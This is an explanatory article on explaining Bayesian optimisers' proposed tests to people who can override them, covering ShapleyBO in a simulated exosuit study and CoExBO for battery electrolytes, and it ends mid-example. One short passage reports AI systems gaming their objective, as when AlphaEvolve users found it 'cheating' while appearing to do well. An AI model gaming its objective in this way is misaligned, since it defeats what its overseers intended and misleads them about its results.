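# Explaining an optimiser's next query to the people who can override it

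## How an optimiser chooses its next test, and what there is to explain

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings of a process when every trial is slow or costly. A computer program, the optimiser, fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to pick the setting to test next, and repeats. Engineers use it to tune machines, chemists to find reaction conditions, and computer scientists to configure machine-learning programs. In many of these applications, a person can run the proposed test, change it or refuse it. A small body of research tries to give that person a reason for the proposal, so that the decision rests on more than habit or a hunch.

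The method is worth using when trials are scarce. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical materials problem with 5 to 15 adjustable variables, where each experiment takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. Researchers therefore explore less than 0.1% of the feasible designs. Trials are even scarcer in laser fusion. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues, 2026) describes facilities that allow 5 to 10 shots a day on only a few days a year, with five laser pulse parameters to set. Testing every combination of ten values for each parameter would take 100,000 shots.

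### One round of the loop

The objective is the quantity to maximise, such as the strength of an alloy or the energy from a fusion shot. The user can learn its value at a setting only by running the test there, and the measurement is usually noisy. The user begins with a handful of tests, which may be chosen at random, spread evenly over the allowed ranges, or suggested by an expert. Each later round follows the same steps, which *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) sets out for automated labs. The optimiser fits a model of the objective, called the surrogate, to all the results so far. It then scores each candidate setting with a formula called the acquisition function and proposes the setting with the highest score. A person or a robot tests it, and the new result is added to the data for the next round. The loop stops when the budget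 runs out or the results stop improving.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown objective as one curve from a large family and gives most weight to the curves that fit the results. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the results at two settings are correlated, on the assumption that nearby settings give similar results. For each untested setting, the process predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which is its measure of uncertainty. The plausible curves lie close together near past tests and spread out farther away, so σ is larger there. With the kernel held fixed, σ depends on where the past tests were and how noisy they were, but not on what they found. This matters for explanation because a large σ means that little testing has been done nearby, and is not evidence that the setting is good.

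The acquisition function turns these two numbers into one. The simplest version to explain, and the one on which much of this research rests, is the upper confidence bound:

score(x) = μ(x) + k × σ(x)

Here x is a setting and k is a positive number that determines how much the uncertainty counts. The score is an optimistic guess at how good the setting could be. Testing where μ is high is exploitation, and testing where σ is high is exploration. In papers where the goal is to minimise a cost or an error, the optimiser instead computes μ − kσ, the lower confidence bound, and proposes the setting where it is smallest. The software package HEBO works this way, as Yu and colleagues point out, so a negative contribution in its output counts in a setting's favour.

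If k grows slowly as the tests accumulate, the average regret per test provably shrinks towards zero under certain assumptions about the objective. Regret is the gap between the best possible result and the result obtained. The schedule in the proof is cautious, with k a little above 5 at the tenth test for 1,000 candidate settings and 90% confidence. In practice people often pick k by hand or tune it, so a proposal partly reflects a choice somebody made before the search began.

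### An oven with two dials

Suppose a baker wants the best cake from a new oven and can vary two parameters, temperature and time. Tasters score each cake out of 100. After several bakes, there are two candidates for the next one. Setting A is a moderate temperature for a moderate time, close to settings that scored well. Setting B is hotter and shorter, in a corner of the range that the baker has hardly tried.

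| Setting | Predicted mean | Uncertainty | Score with k = 2 | Score with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | 74 | 72 |
| B | 64 | 6 | 76 | 70 |

The two columns differ only in k, the weight on uncertainty. With k = 2 the optimiser proposes B, although the surrogate predicts a worse cake from B than from A. With k = 1 it proposes A. The choice switches at k = 1.5, where both settings score 73.

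A different acquisition function can also reverse the choice. Expected improvement, another standard one, averages the amount by which a setting might beat the best result so far. If the best cake to date scored 69, the expected improvement is about 1.4 points at A and 0.7 at B, so an optimiser with the same surrogate would propose A. An accurate description of the surrogate alone therefore cannot explain the proposal.

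B looks like a mistake to the baker, who is probably right that it will make a worse next cake. If the errors at A and B are independent and follow a bell curve, B has only about a one in six chance of being the better setting. But a bake at B would be more informative. A's true value is probably within two standard deviations of its mean, between 66 and 74, so another bake there can't change much. The same range for B is 52 to 76, and a bake there also gives the surrogate information about the whole hot, short corner. Suppose the cake from B scores 61. The surrogate's mean at B falls to about 61, its standard deviation there shrinks to perhaps 1, and the optimiser's score for B drops to 63, below A's 74. The test has ruled out the corner, which may have been worth one mediocre cake, but someone who saw only the cake would call the test a failure.

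Real users react in much this way. In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) asked 40 novice designers to tune a touch technique for virtual reality. Half searched on their own, and half tested 40 designs that a Bayesian optimiser picked. Most of the second group said that the optimiser led them to better designs over time, yet they were confused when, as one put it, "the new proposal suddenly appeared to be worse". Some thought the program was broken, and others wondered whether their own poor performance was the cause. Ten of the 20 wanted some form of explanation. The designers expected each proposal to improve on the one before, which Bayesian optimisation does not guarantee. This evidence comes from interviews with novices on a single task, but the misreading follows so directly from the arithmetic above that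 other users probably share it.

A bad test can be unpleasant as well as puzzling. *Continual Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2025) notes that early exploration may land on severely suboptimal settings, which spoils the experience for the user. This matters most where the user is part of the test, as with a device worn on the body. Wakabayashi and Otsuka observe that an optimiser may also propose a setting it has already tested. Repeating a test can be a sensible way to measure noise or confirm an apparent winner, though it can look just as foolish as exploration.

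### Four things an explanation might address

"Why B?" is several questions at once, and a correct answer to one of them can leave the others untouched.

An explanation may describe what the surrogate predicts. In the oven case, it would give a mean of 64 with an uncertainty of 6, and might add that high temperature lowers the mean. Machine-learning models are ordinarily explained this way. On its own, such an explanation makes the proposal more confusing, because it gives the baker good reasons to expect a poor cake.

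Or it may address why this proposal scored highest. The answer then lies in the acquisition function, which adds 64 and 12 to give 76, more than any other setting scores. Shapley values, used in the exosuit study, can also divide the score between temperature and time. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues show fusion scientists separate breakdowns of the acquisition score, the predicted mean and the uncertainty, which keeps this question apart from the one about predictions. Chan and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, telling users whether the optimiser is exploring or exploiting. That would help, but it simplifies the upper confidence bound, which uses one formula and doesn't switch between modes. Even the "safe" setting A gets 4 of its 74 points from uncertainty.

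People often have a particular alternative in mind, and then the useful explanation is why the proposal beat it. B scores 6 points less than A on predicted mean but 8 points more for uncertainty, so it wins by 2. At a seminar of 39 specialists in November 2025, a working group imagined an unsatisfied user asking "Why did you not select x′?" The group's proposal, in the report by Branke, Hutter and colleagues, *Bayesian Optimisation*, is to look for the smallest change in the circumstances of the problem that would make the user's choice at least as good as the optimiser's. The group also allows for users who specify only part of an alternative. A baker who asks "why not a cooler oven?" has named a temperature but no time, and the fair comparison is with the best time at that temperature.

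The working group's version concerns the true objective, which nobody knows, so a proper answer may take further expensive tests. A contrast between acquisition scores needs no further tests, because scoring any setting takes the optimiser very little computation. This contrast explains the optimiser's choice, but only an answer about the true objective can settle whether the user's setting would have been better.

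Finally, an explanation may cover what the search has learned overall. Branke and colleagues list what people tend to ask at the end: how far the solution might be from the best possible one, how robust it is, which variables matter most, and when another solution would be better. A baker could learn that time hardly matters below a certain temperature. This may shape many later decisions, but it need not explain why the optimiser chose B for the eighth bake.

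### What the person may know

The surrogate contains only the tests and whatever assumptions someone built in. If it contained everything relevant, explanations would serve mainly to reassure. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) argues that automated labs fail more often because of physical problems in the loop than because the optimiser is slightly weak. Its examples are mostly constraints that nobody wrote down: mixtures that separate, dispensers that clog, gels that set too early, instrument settings outside the working range. A technician may see at a glance that a proposal would run into one of these. The baker may know that the paper lining scorches at B's temperature.

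The objective may be wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which a system satisfied the task as defined but missed what its designers intended, and warns that this can happen to any program that maximises an objective. Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs by having a language model rewrite code, had the same problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one of them recalls that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating", and users had to work out step by step how to state what they wanted. If the baker's score came from a camera that rewards a brown crust, the optimiser would propose recipes that burn the cake, even though every explanation of its proposals could be accurate.

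Measurements also fail when a sensor drifts, a sample breaks or a result goes missing. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns against treating a degraded or missing measurement after a failed preparation as proof that the design is infeasible, because the optimiser then learns the wrong boundary. Someone who saw that the oven door was left open can attribute the low score to the door, but the surrogate is fitted only to the score and will steer later proposals away from a good region.

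These are the reasons for letting a person override a proposal, meaning reject or replace it. Yu and colleagues note that expert intuition is often tacit and hard to put into mathematics, so letting the expert step in can be easier than building the knowledge into the model. Their procedure changes the loop only slightly. When the situation calls for human judgement, the optimiser presents several high-scoring candidates, and the expert either picks one or rejects them all and names another setting. The result of the next test goes into the data as usual.

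Overrides can also do harm. A baker who refuses every proposal with a lower predicted mean than some alternative has in effect set k to zero, which switches off exploration. The study by Chan and colleagues shows what tends to happen when people explore too little. Designers who searched alone tried 271 designs each on average, compared with 40 in the optimiser's group, but covered less of the design space, and several admitted spending most of their time on fine-tuning. Their final designs were as fast as the other group's but less accurate. An explanation should therefore help people tell whether a strange proposal comes from a real gap in the data or from a missing constraint or a bad reading.

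### Trust and appropriate reliance

Developers of explanation tools often say they want to foster trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as an attitude, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is the act of following the advice. A person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or like it and ignore it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with advice from AI systems. It treats reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Accepting bad advice is over-reliance and rejecting good advice is under-reliance. A baker who accepts all advice might report high trust on a questionnaire and still put a scorched lining in the oven.

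Most of those experiments used questions with a right answer. An optimiser's proposal has none, and the quality of the next cake is a poor substitute. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which judges the person by whether the advice turned out to be correct, from strategy-graded reliance, which judges whether deferring was the better bet beforehand. The baker who accepted B and got a 61 relied too much by the first standard, but may have done well by the second. Judging the strategy also means considering later bakes, because B's expected score was below A's from the start and any advantage it had lay in how it would help those bakes.

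Appropriate reliance on an optimiser therefore means accepting its proposals when they are better than one's own alternative and overriding them when they are worse. The better proposal is the one expected to benefit the whole search more, given what the person and the optimiser knew at the time. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need an objective whose best setting they already know, or enough repeated searches to average out the luck of single tests.

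## The exosuit study: how much each parameter contributed to a proposal

A soft back exosuit is a wearable device that reduces strain on the back when its wearer bends and lifts. Two settings, the lifting gain and the lowering gain, control how much it helps on the way up and on the way down. People differ in the assistance they prefer, and nobody can write down a formula for comfort, so engineers search for each wearer's best pair of gains by trial and error, often with a Bayesian optimiser choosing the trials. The wearer feels the effect of every pair the optimiser proposes, including the exploratory ones, and usually nobody involved knows why it chose that pair.

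*Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration For Exosuit Personalization* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ShapleyBO. The method builds on Croppi's master's thesis at LMU Munich and first appeared in a preprint, *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). Machine-learning researchers often apply the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, to a model's predictions. ShapleyBO applies it to the acquisition function to calculate how much each parameter contributed to a proposal. The researchers then tested in simulation whether these contributions could guide a human partner's decision to override a proposal.

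### Dividing the score between the parameters

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among the players. ShapleyBO treats the parameters as the players and the acquisition score as the proceeds. Measuring a player's contribution requires comparing the results with and without that player, but a parameter can't simply be removed, since an oven, for example, always has some temperature. The usual substitute is to let the missing parameter vary over its allowed range and take the average score.

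Write v(S) for the average score when the parameters in a set S have their proposed values and all the others vary. If there are p parameters, the share of parameter j is

φⱼ(v) = Σ [ |S|! × (p − 1 − |S|)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parameters that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of parameters in S. The first bracket is a weight, the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. The second bracket is the change in the score when j is added to S. The Shapley value is therefore j's average contribution over all the orders in which the parameters could be added.

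Take the baker's setting B, the hot, short bake that the optimiser proposed with k = 2. Suppose the surrogate gives these averages:

| Values fixed at B's | Predicted mean | Uncertainty | Score with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| Temperature only | 62 | 5 | 72 |
| Time only | 50 | 6 | 62 |
| Both | 64 | 6 | 76 |

The top row averages over every oven setting, including lukewarm ones that leave the batter raw. Temperature adds 12 points if it is fixed first (from 60 to 72) and 14 if it is fixed second (from 62 to 76), so its share is the average, 13. Time adds 2 points if it is fixed first and 4 if it is fixed second, so its share is 3.

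Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies these four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole difference, and here 13 and 3 add up to the 16 points between the average score of 60 and B's 76. The dummy-player axiom requires a share of zero for a parameter that doesn't change the score in any combination, which is presumably true of the colour of the oven door. Symmetry requires equal shares for two parameters that have the same effect in every combination. Linearity requires that if a score is a weighted sum of other quantities, each parameter's share of the score is the same weighted sum of its shares of those quantities.

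The number of sets to evaluate grows from four with two parameters to 32,768 with 15, and each set needs an average over many settings, so ShapleyBO estimates the shares by sampling. To estimate parameter j's share, it draws a random setting and a random order of the parameters. It then builds two hybrid settings, in which the parameters before j have their proposed values and those after j have their random values. One hybrid uses the proposed value of j and the other uses the random value. The difference between their scores is one estimate of j's contribution, and ShapleyBO averages many of these to estimate j's share.

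A separate routine checks whether the sample is large enough by comparing the sum of the estimated shares with the total they should add up to. It accepts the sample if the discrepancy is smaller than the smallest gap between any two parameters' shares. Rodemann and colleagues reason that the ranking would then stay the same even if the entire discrepancy came from one parameter. This is a sensible precaution, although it can miss errors that cancel, where one share is too high and another too low by the same amount.

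### Separating exploitation from exploration

The upper confidence bound is a weighted sum, so linearity splits each parameter's share in two:

φⱼ(μ + kσ) = φⱼ(μ) + k × φⱼ(σ)

For B, temperature raises the mean by 12 or 14 points, depending on the order, and never changes the uncertainty, so its average of 13 points is all exploitation. Time doesn't raise the mean if it comes first and raises it by 2 if it comes second, an average of 1 point. It also raises the uncertainty by 1 in either order, which k doubles to 2, so time's 3 points are 1 of exploitation and 2 of exploration. A baker could conclude that B scores well mainly because its temperature is predicted to give a decent cake, and that its short baking time adds a little, mostly because the baker has tried few short bakes.

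Splitting a parameter's contribution into mean and uncertainty shares requires an acquisition function that is a sum of a mean term and an uncertainty term. ShapleyBO can also divide expected improvement between temperature and time, but it can't split those contributions further into mean and uncertainty shares, because expected improvement is not such a sum.

A large exploration share for the lifting gain means that the surrogate's prediction is unusually uncertain at the proposed value, and that uncertainty falls only when the setting is tested. *Explaining AI Decisions* (2025), a plain-language account from MCML, the Munich research centre to which several members of the team belong, gives the sample explanation "the lifting gain strongly reduced uncertainty". A wearer might take this to mean that the setting is already well understood, which is nearly the opposite of what the share indicates.

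To check the split, Rodemann and colleagues ran the optimiser on a mathematical function with four parameters, each known to affect the result more than the one before. They ran a 60-test search 30 times, and the parameters' shares came out in the expected order. With a larger weight on uncertainty, exploration counted for more early in the search and gave way to exploitation later, as one would hope.

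Late in the search, the uncertainty shares counted against the proposals because the optimiser was testing settings where it was less uncertain than average. The authors interpret this as giving up some exploration for a better mean, which is true if the comparison is with an average setting.

### Noise that more testing cannot remove

Some of an optimiser's uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the tests accumulate. Noise is different, because the same setting may give different results however often one tests it. If some settings are noisier than others, many users would rather have a steady one than an erratic one with the same average. An acquisition function for such users, which the optimiser minimises, is

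score(x) = μ(x) − τ × σ(x) + α × ε(x)

Here σ is the reducible uncertainty, ε is an estimate of the noise, and τ and α are positive weights. Lower scores are better, so the optimiser favours settings with more reducible uncertainty and less noise. An explanation that combined the two could show them cancelling out, but linearity allows each parameter's contributions to σ and ε to be shown separately.

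Rodemann and colleagues tried this on the function θ₁² + 2θ₂², with both parameters running from −15 to 15. They added a noise term that falls from 900 to 0 as θ₁ goes from the bottom of its range to the top, and only from 9 to 0 for θ₂. A faithful explanation should therefore credit θ₂ mostly with improving the mean and θ₁ mostly with avoiding noise. The shares were as follows, with negative numbers counting in a proposal's favour:

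| Round | Parameter | Mean | Reducible uncertainty | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₁ | −100.2 | 2.4 | −13.9 | −111.8 |
| 1 | θ₂ | −163.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | −159.4 |
| 2 | θ₁ | −87.8 | 2.4 | −37.7 | −123.1 |
| 2 | θ₂ | −165.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 | −160.3 |
| Average of 60 rounds, 30 searches | θ₁ | −48.5 | 4.2 | −87.3 | – |
| Average of 60 rounds, 30 searches | θ₂ | −157.7 | 6.9 | 0.2 | – |

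The parts in each of the first four rows add up to about the total, so they evidently already include the weights and signs. The averages match the prediction well. θ₁ contributes nearly all of the noise avoidance, and θ₂ contributes about three times as much as θ₁ to the mean.

The function is simple enough to calculate what the mean shares should be. The average of 2θ₂² over its range is 150, so setting θ₂ to its best value, 0, improves the function by 150 compared with an average setting, close to the reported share of 157.7. The corresponding limit for θ₁ is 75. Its average share was only 48.5, probably because the least noisy end of its range is at 15, far from the best value for the mean, and the optimiser had to compromise between the two. In round 1, however, θ₁ received a mean share of 100.2, more than any value of θ₁ can earn, probably because the surrogate had few results to go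 on and had the wrong shape. The shares describe the optimiser's estimates. An accurate account of a wrong estimate is still useful to a user who can spot the error, but a user who took the 100.2 as a fact about the process would be misled.

The preprint also divides the reducible uncertainty into a part due to scarce data and a part due to doubt about the choice of surrogate. This version works only with a single parameter, so it cannot divide the uncertainty among parameters. Rodemann and colleagues tried it on measurements from nine users of powered walking aids.

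### Better than average, or better than the alternative

Add up the oven shares by component instead of by parameter, and the predicted mean supplies 14 of B's 16 points. The baker would conclude that B is mainly exploitation. Yet B beats A, the moderate setting, only because of its uncertainty:

| Comparison | From the mean | From uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against an average setting | +14 | +2 | +16 |
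| A against an average setting | +20 | −6 | +14 |
| B against A | −6 | +8 | +2 |

Both explanations of B are arithmetically correct, but one compares B with the average setting and the other compares it with its closest rival. Almost any serious candidate has a far better predicted mean than the average setting, so a comparison with the average will tend to make exploitation look like the main reason for every proposal. Uncertainty can also count against a proposal in the Shapley values and still decide the choice, because a candidate with slightly less uncertainty than average may have much more than its closest rival.

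The third row of the table is the first row minus the second. A contrastive explanation therefore only requires running the same calculation on the baker's alternative and taking the difference. CoExBO, a system for battery design, similarly shows Shapley values to the expert for more than one candidate.

A can also replace the average, so that a parameter missing from the set S takes A's value instead of varying. This needs the surrogate's predictions for two mixed settings. Suppose that B's temperature with A's time has a mean of 58 and an uncertainty of 5, and A's temperature with B's time has a mean of 66 and an uncertainty of 3. Their scores are 68 and 72. Changing the temperature from A's to B's then lowers the score by 6 points if it happens before the change in time and raises it by 4 if it happens after, so temperature's share is −1 and time's is 3. Temperature contributed 13 of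 the 16 points in the comparison with an average setting, but here it counts slightly against B. Its share consists of −7 for the mean and +6 for exploration, which is much closer to the baker's own view that B is too hot.

The average also depends on the ranges someone chose at the start. If the baker had ruled out lukewarm ovens, the average cake would have been better and temperature would have received less credit, even if the surrogate's predictions for A and B were the same. A person deciding whether to replace B with A needs a comparison of those two settings, which ShapleyBO in its basic form doesn't provide.

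### Using the shares to decide when to override

The exosuit experiment began with real preferences, collected by Arens, Quirk and colleagues (2025) in *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit*. The data cover 15 healthy adults who lifted a two-kilogram load in three blocks of 12 comparisons each. In each comparison, they tried two pairs of gains, one after the other, and said which they preferred. Each person's preferences were consistent from block to block but differed from other people's, and the wearers generally wanted more help with lifting than with lowering.

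Participants chose between two settings rather than scoring them, so Rodemann and colleagues had to turn the choices into an objective. They used a statistical model that treats each choice as a noisy comparison of two hidden utilities. This gave one utility function per block. They averaged each person's three functions, smoothed the result, and treated it as the truth about that person. Nobody wore the suit again, but the researchers could look up the function's value for any pair of gains and repeat each search as often as they liked.

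The human partner was also a program. It was a second Bayesian optimiser, with the same kind of surrogate and acquisition function as the main one but different data and a different weight on uncertainty. Whenever the "human" overrode a proposal, the second optimiser supplied the setting to test instead. Five agents differed in when this happened:

| Agent | When the simulated human's setting replaces the proposal | Overrides in 10 rounds |
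|---|---|---|
| Optimiser alone | Never | 0 |
| Simulated human alone | Every round | 10 |
| Parameter team | When the ratio of lifting gain to lowering gain is too far from the human's | Not reported |
| Fixed-schedule team | Every second round | 5 |
| Shapley team | When the ratio of the two gains' Shapley mean contributions is too far from the human's | Not reported |

"Too far" meant a factor of two in either direction. The Shapley team accepted a proposal if

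1/2 < (φ_lift / φ_lower) ÷ r < 2

where φ_lift and φ_lower are the two gains' shares of the predicted mean at the proposal, and r is the average of the same ratio over the simulated human's own search. Suppose that the lifting gain contributed three times as much as the lowering gain, on average, in the human's search. The team would then accept any proposal with a ratio between 1.5 and 6, and override the rest. The parameter team used the same test on the gains themselves.

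For each person and each agent, Rodemann and colleagues simulated 40 searches of 10 rounds, starting from three initial tests. They recorded the best utility found so far after each round. For each of the 15 people, the Shapley team did better on average than all four others, and the advantage was statistically significant at the 95% level for 10 of the 15.

The result is consistent, and the comparison with the parameter team is the most interesting part. Both teams had the same partner and the same tolerance, and differed only in whether they compared the proposed gains or the gains' contributions. The paper concludes that no other notion of alignment could replace the Shapley values without a loss of efficiency. That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on a comparison with only one alternative, and a weak one. A ratio of gains ignores the overall level of assistance. For example,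 gains of 0.2 and 0.1 have the same ratio as 0.8 and 0.4, although the second pair gives four times as much help. A rule that measured the distance between the proposed setting and the human's preferred one would have been a stronger alternative.

The Shapley rule has its own flaw, because it can't distinguish two positive contributions from two negative ones. Contributions of 6 and 2 points have a ratio of 3, and so do contributions of −6 and −2, so a proposal that both gains make worse than average can pass as well aligned with the human's view. The rule also uses only the mean contributions and discards the exploration shares. This was deliberate, since filtering out uncertainty leaves a cleaner picture of which gain matters. But the experiment therefore didn't test whether telling people about exploration helps them accept a proposal that is odd for good reasons, which is where the novices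 in the study by Chan and colleagues went wrong.

The 40 searches for each person differ only in their random elements, so running more would narrow the error bars without adding any evidence about people. The recorded measure, the best result so far, also favours bold searches because it never falls, however unpleasant the latest test. The preprint states its hypotheses in terms of cumulative regret, which adds up the shortfall at every test and would be a fairer measure for someone wearing the device.

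### What the simulated human knew

The second optimiser, which simulated the human, started with 90 earlier data points from part of the space of settings. The main optimiser started with three and would have 13 by the end of the search. The simulated human therefore had far more information about the wearer's preferences at the start than the main optimiser could collect in the entire experiment.

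When Rodemann and colleagues reduced this advantage by sharply cutting the human's prior data, the optimiser working alone beat every team with the human, including the Shapley team. They conclude that the human needs "a certain advantage in knowledge" for the collaboration to succeed. This is because the rule detects when the proposal and the human differ on the relative importance of the two gains, but doesn't determine which of them is right. Overriding the proposal when they differ makes sense if the human is usually better informed. Otherwise, the rule will replace good proposals with bad ones.

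The Shapley team also beat the simulated human working alone, so the human's knowledge was not enough by itself. One possible reason is that the human explored much more, with a weight on uncertainty of 200 against the optimiser's 20, and may have gained from a more conservative partner. However, changing these weights made little difference, and a run with both at 40 gave similar results.

A program of this kind is a common substitute for an expert. *Human-AI Collaborative Bayesian Optimisation* (A V, Rana and colleagues, 2022), the source of the fixed schedule, also used a second optimiser as the expert and had it step in every third round. To justify this substitute, A V and colleagues cited earlier findings by Borji and Itti that people searching for a maximum behave somewhat like Bayesian optimisers, mixing exploration with exploitation. Their simulated expert had information about how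 smoothly the objective varies in each direction, but not about where its maximum lies. After each correction, their optimiser also adjusted its surrogate so that the expert's setting would have outscored its own. Rodemann and colleagues describe their five agents as identical except for when the human intervenes, so their fixed-schedule team seems to have lacked this learning step. If so, outperforming that team is little evidence of outperforming the full method of A V and colleagues.

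People probably don't search like this. The designers whom Chan and colleagues observed explored too little, while a partner with a weight of 200 on uncertainty strongly favours exploration. A more basic difference is in what the human contributes. A real wearer may know that a strap has slipped or that yesterday's shift left one shoulder sore, whereas the simulated human just had more data about the same objective. An engineer with 90 such data points would do better to give them to the optimiser than to hold them back and override its proposals. The experiment therefore leaves out most of the reasons for having a person in the loop.

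### How often each agent intervened

The study's design fixed how often the optimiser was overridden in three conditions: never for the optimiser alone, always for the human alone, and in half the rounds for the fixed-schedule team. The preprint's supplement reports results for all 15 people but gives no override counts for the two teams that used a rule.

This omission makes the main result hard to interpret. Suppose the Shapley rule led to three overrides in ten rounds and the parameter rule to eight. The Shapley team might then have won because three overrides work better than eight when the partner explores so heavily, not because it picked the right rounds. A team that overrides in random rounds, exactly as often as the Shapley team, would separate these explanations. If the Shapley team still did better, the shares would have helped it choose when to override.

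As robustness checks, Rodemann and colleagues varied the tolerance of the rule and found no significant change in performance. They also replaced the rule with one learned from earlier searches by a decision tree, a method that produces simple yes-or-no conditions. With one such tree, the team rejected any proposal in which the lifting gain's contribution to the mean fell below −11.05, whatever the lowering gain contributed. Performance again stayed about the same. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that the finding doesn't depend on such details, but the results would fit equally well if mixing the two optimisers helps and the exact choice of rounds matters little.

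### From a ratio to a reader

A program played the human in the experiment, so no one read an explanation. The Shapley team compared two ratios, one of which came from that program's internal calculations. An engineer wouldn't have that ratio, so she would have to look at the shares, recall how much each gain usually matters for this wearer, and decide whether the difference is large enough to act on. The experiment suggests that the shares contain information a well-informed partner can use, at least if the timing of the overrides is what helped. It can't show that a person would extract that information, or would do so in the few minutes between trials.

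Accounts for a wider audience have sometimes made it less clear that the experiments were simulated. MCML writes that engineers "could watch" the explanations in real time and decide whether to accept or override, and mentions the simulation only further down. Despite its title, Theobald (2025), *Explainable AI Makes Exoskeletons Understandable—and Ready for Everyday Use*, states more clearly that the method has so far run only on simulation data from a real exosuit and that user studies are to come next. In the same article, Arens expects that users who see the reasons will be able to rule out senseless settings and avoid unnecessary tests. He also notes that sessions with real wearers are demanding, which partly explains why the group began with a simulation.

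Rodemann and colleagues list a user study as future work and suggest that the override rule would need an intuitive or visual interface. They also leave open how stable the shares are. A different kernel, a different random seed or a little more noise could change the surrogate, and with it the credit each gain receives. The risk is greatest in the early rounds, when the surrogate is based on only a few results. An exosuit engineer with time for ten trials would make every decision in those rounds.

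## The battery study: explained pairs of proposals for expert choice

In the study of CoExBO (Collaborative and Explainable Bayesian Optimization), four battery researchers played the role that a program had played in the exosuit experiment. A team mostly at the University of Oxford developed CoExBO, described it in *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2023) and presented it at AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

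The task was to find a good electrolyte, the liquid that carries lithium ions between the electrodes of a battery. An electrolyte is a lithium salt dissolved in a mixture of solvents, and the proportions affect how well it conducts. No simulator predicts this reliably, so labs have to mix and measure. Chemists know a lot about these liquids, but much of it is hard to express in numbers. With CoExBO, they only have to choose which of two settings looks better, whereas some earlier methods require them to supply a probability distribution for the location of the best setting or to name the next setting themselves.

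### One round

At the start of each round, CoExBO generates two candidates. The standard candidate is the setting with the highest upper confidence bound, as in ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The preference-based candidate is the setting that scores highest when that formula is modified to include a model of the expert's preferences. The expert looks at explanations of both candidates and picks one. CoExBO adds this choice to its record of the expert's preferences and, once the chosen setting has been tested, adds the result to the surrogate's data. The expert then receives an estimate of the probability that the choice was correct.

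Each round uses only one test. In some earlier schemes, the person and the optimiser each test their own choice, which wastes tests whenever one choice is clearly better.

The closest a CoExBO user can come to overriding the optimiser is to pick the preference-based candidate. Users who see that the salt won't dissolve in either mixture must still choose one of the two, whereas the procedure that Yu and colleagues describe lets the expert reject every candidate and name another. The preference-based candidate also reflects the surrogate's predictions as well as the expert's preferences, and the predictions can outweigh a preference that is weak or poorly supported.

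### Learning preferences from pairs

Before the search begins, CoExBO shows the expert random pairs of settings, 100 of them by default, and asks which of each pair is more likely to be the best. It fits a Gaussian process to the answers. For any two settings x and x′, this preference model estimates g(x, x′), the degree to which the expert would prefer x to x′. Averaging over all possible rivals gives each setting a single score:

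preference(x) = average of g(x, x′) over all x′

If the baker would choose the moderate setting A over 80% of the other oven settings, A scores about 0.8. The model's uncertainty is large where the expert has made few or contradictory comparisons. Each choice the expert makes during the search adds a comparison, so the model can adjust if the expert's opinions change as the results come in.

CoExBO then has to convert the preference scores into the units of the objective, such as points for a cake. A baker who always prefers A to B hasn't said whether the difference is one point or twenty, so CoExBO sets its size from the spread of the results so far. The printed formula multiplies the preference score by the mean of the results and adds their standard deviation. Since the optimiser first rescales the results to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this would give every setting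 the same value. The mean and standard deviation were probably swapped by mistake.

### How the expert's influence fades

At a given setting, let μ and σ² be the surrogate's mean and variance, and let m and v be the preference model's mean and variance after conversion. In round t, CoExBO first makes the preference model look less certain than it is, by increasing its variance to

V = v + γt²σ²

where γ is a positive number that controls how fast the expert's influence fades. It then combines the two models, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance:

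combined mean = w × m + (1 − w) × μ

combined variance = (1 − w) × σ²

w = σ² / (σ² + V)

Here w is the weight on the expert's preferences. Substituting for V and dividing the top and bottom by σ² gives

w = 1 / (1 + γt² + v/σ²)

The ratio v/σ² can't be negative, so w is at most 1/(1 + γt²). Adachi and colleagues set γ to 0.01 in their simulations and give no other value for the battery tasks. With that value, the expert's preferences have at most half the weight in round 10, a fifth in round 20 and 1/17 in round 40.

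The ratio v/σ² reduces the weight further when the preference model is unsure. If the preference model is as uncertain as the surrogate, the weight in round 10 is a third instead of a half. Near past tests, where σ is small, preferences count for very little, so a lab result quickly outweighs a mistaken belief about that setting. This is the main improvement over πBO, an earlier method by Hvarfner and colleagues that inspired CoExBO. πBO also reduces the expert's influence over time, but it multiplies the acquisition score by the expert's belief at every setting, even where the surrogate is already confident.

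The combined variance is always smaller than the surrogate's own, so preferences reduce the bonus for exploration as well as shifting the mean. Take the baker's two settings again. The surrogate predicts 70 for A with an uncertainty of 2, and 64 for B, the hot, short bake, with an uncertainty of 6. Suppose that the baker's preferences convert to 72 points for A and 52 for B, and that the preference model is certain of them, so that w takes its largest possible value. With k = 2, the scores are:

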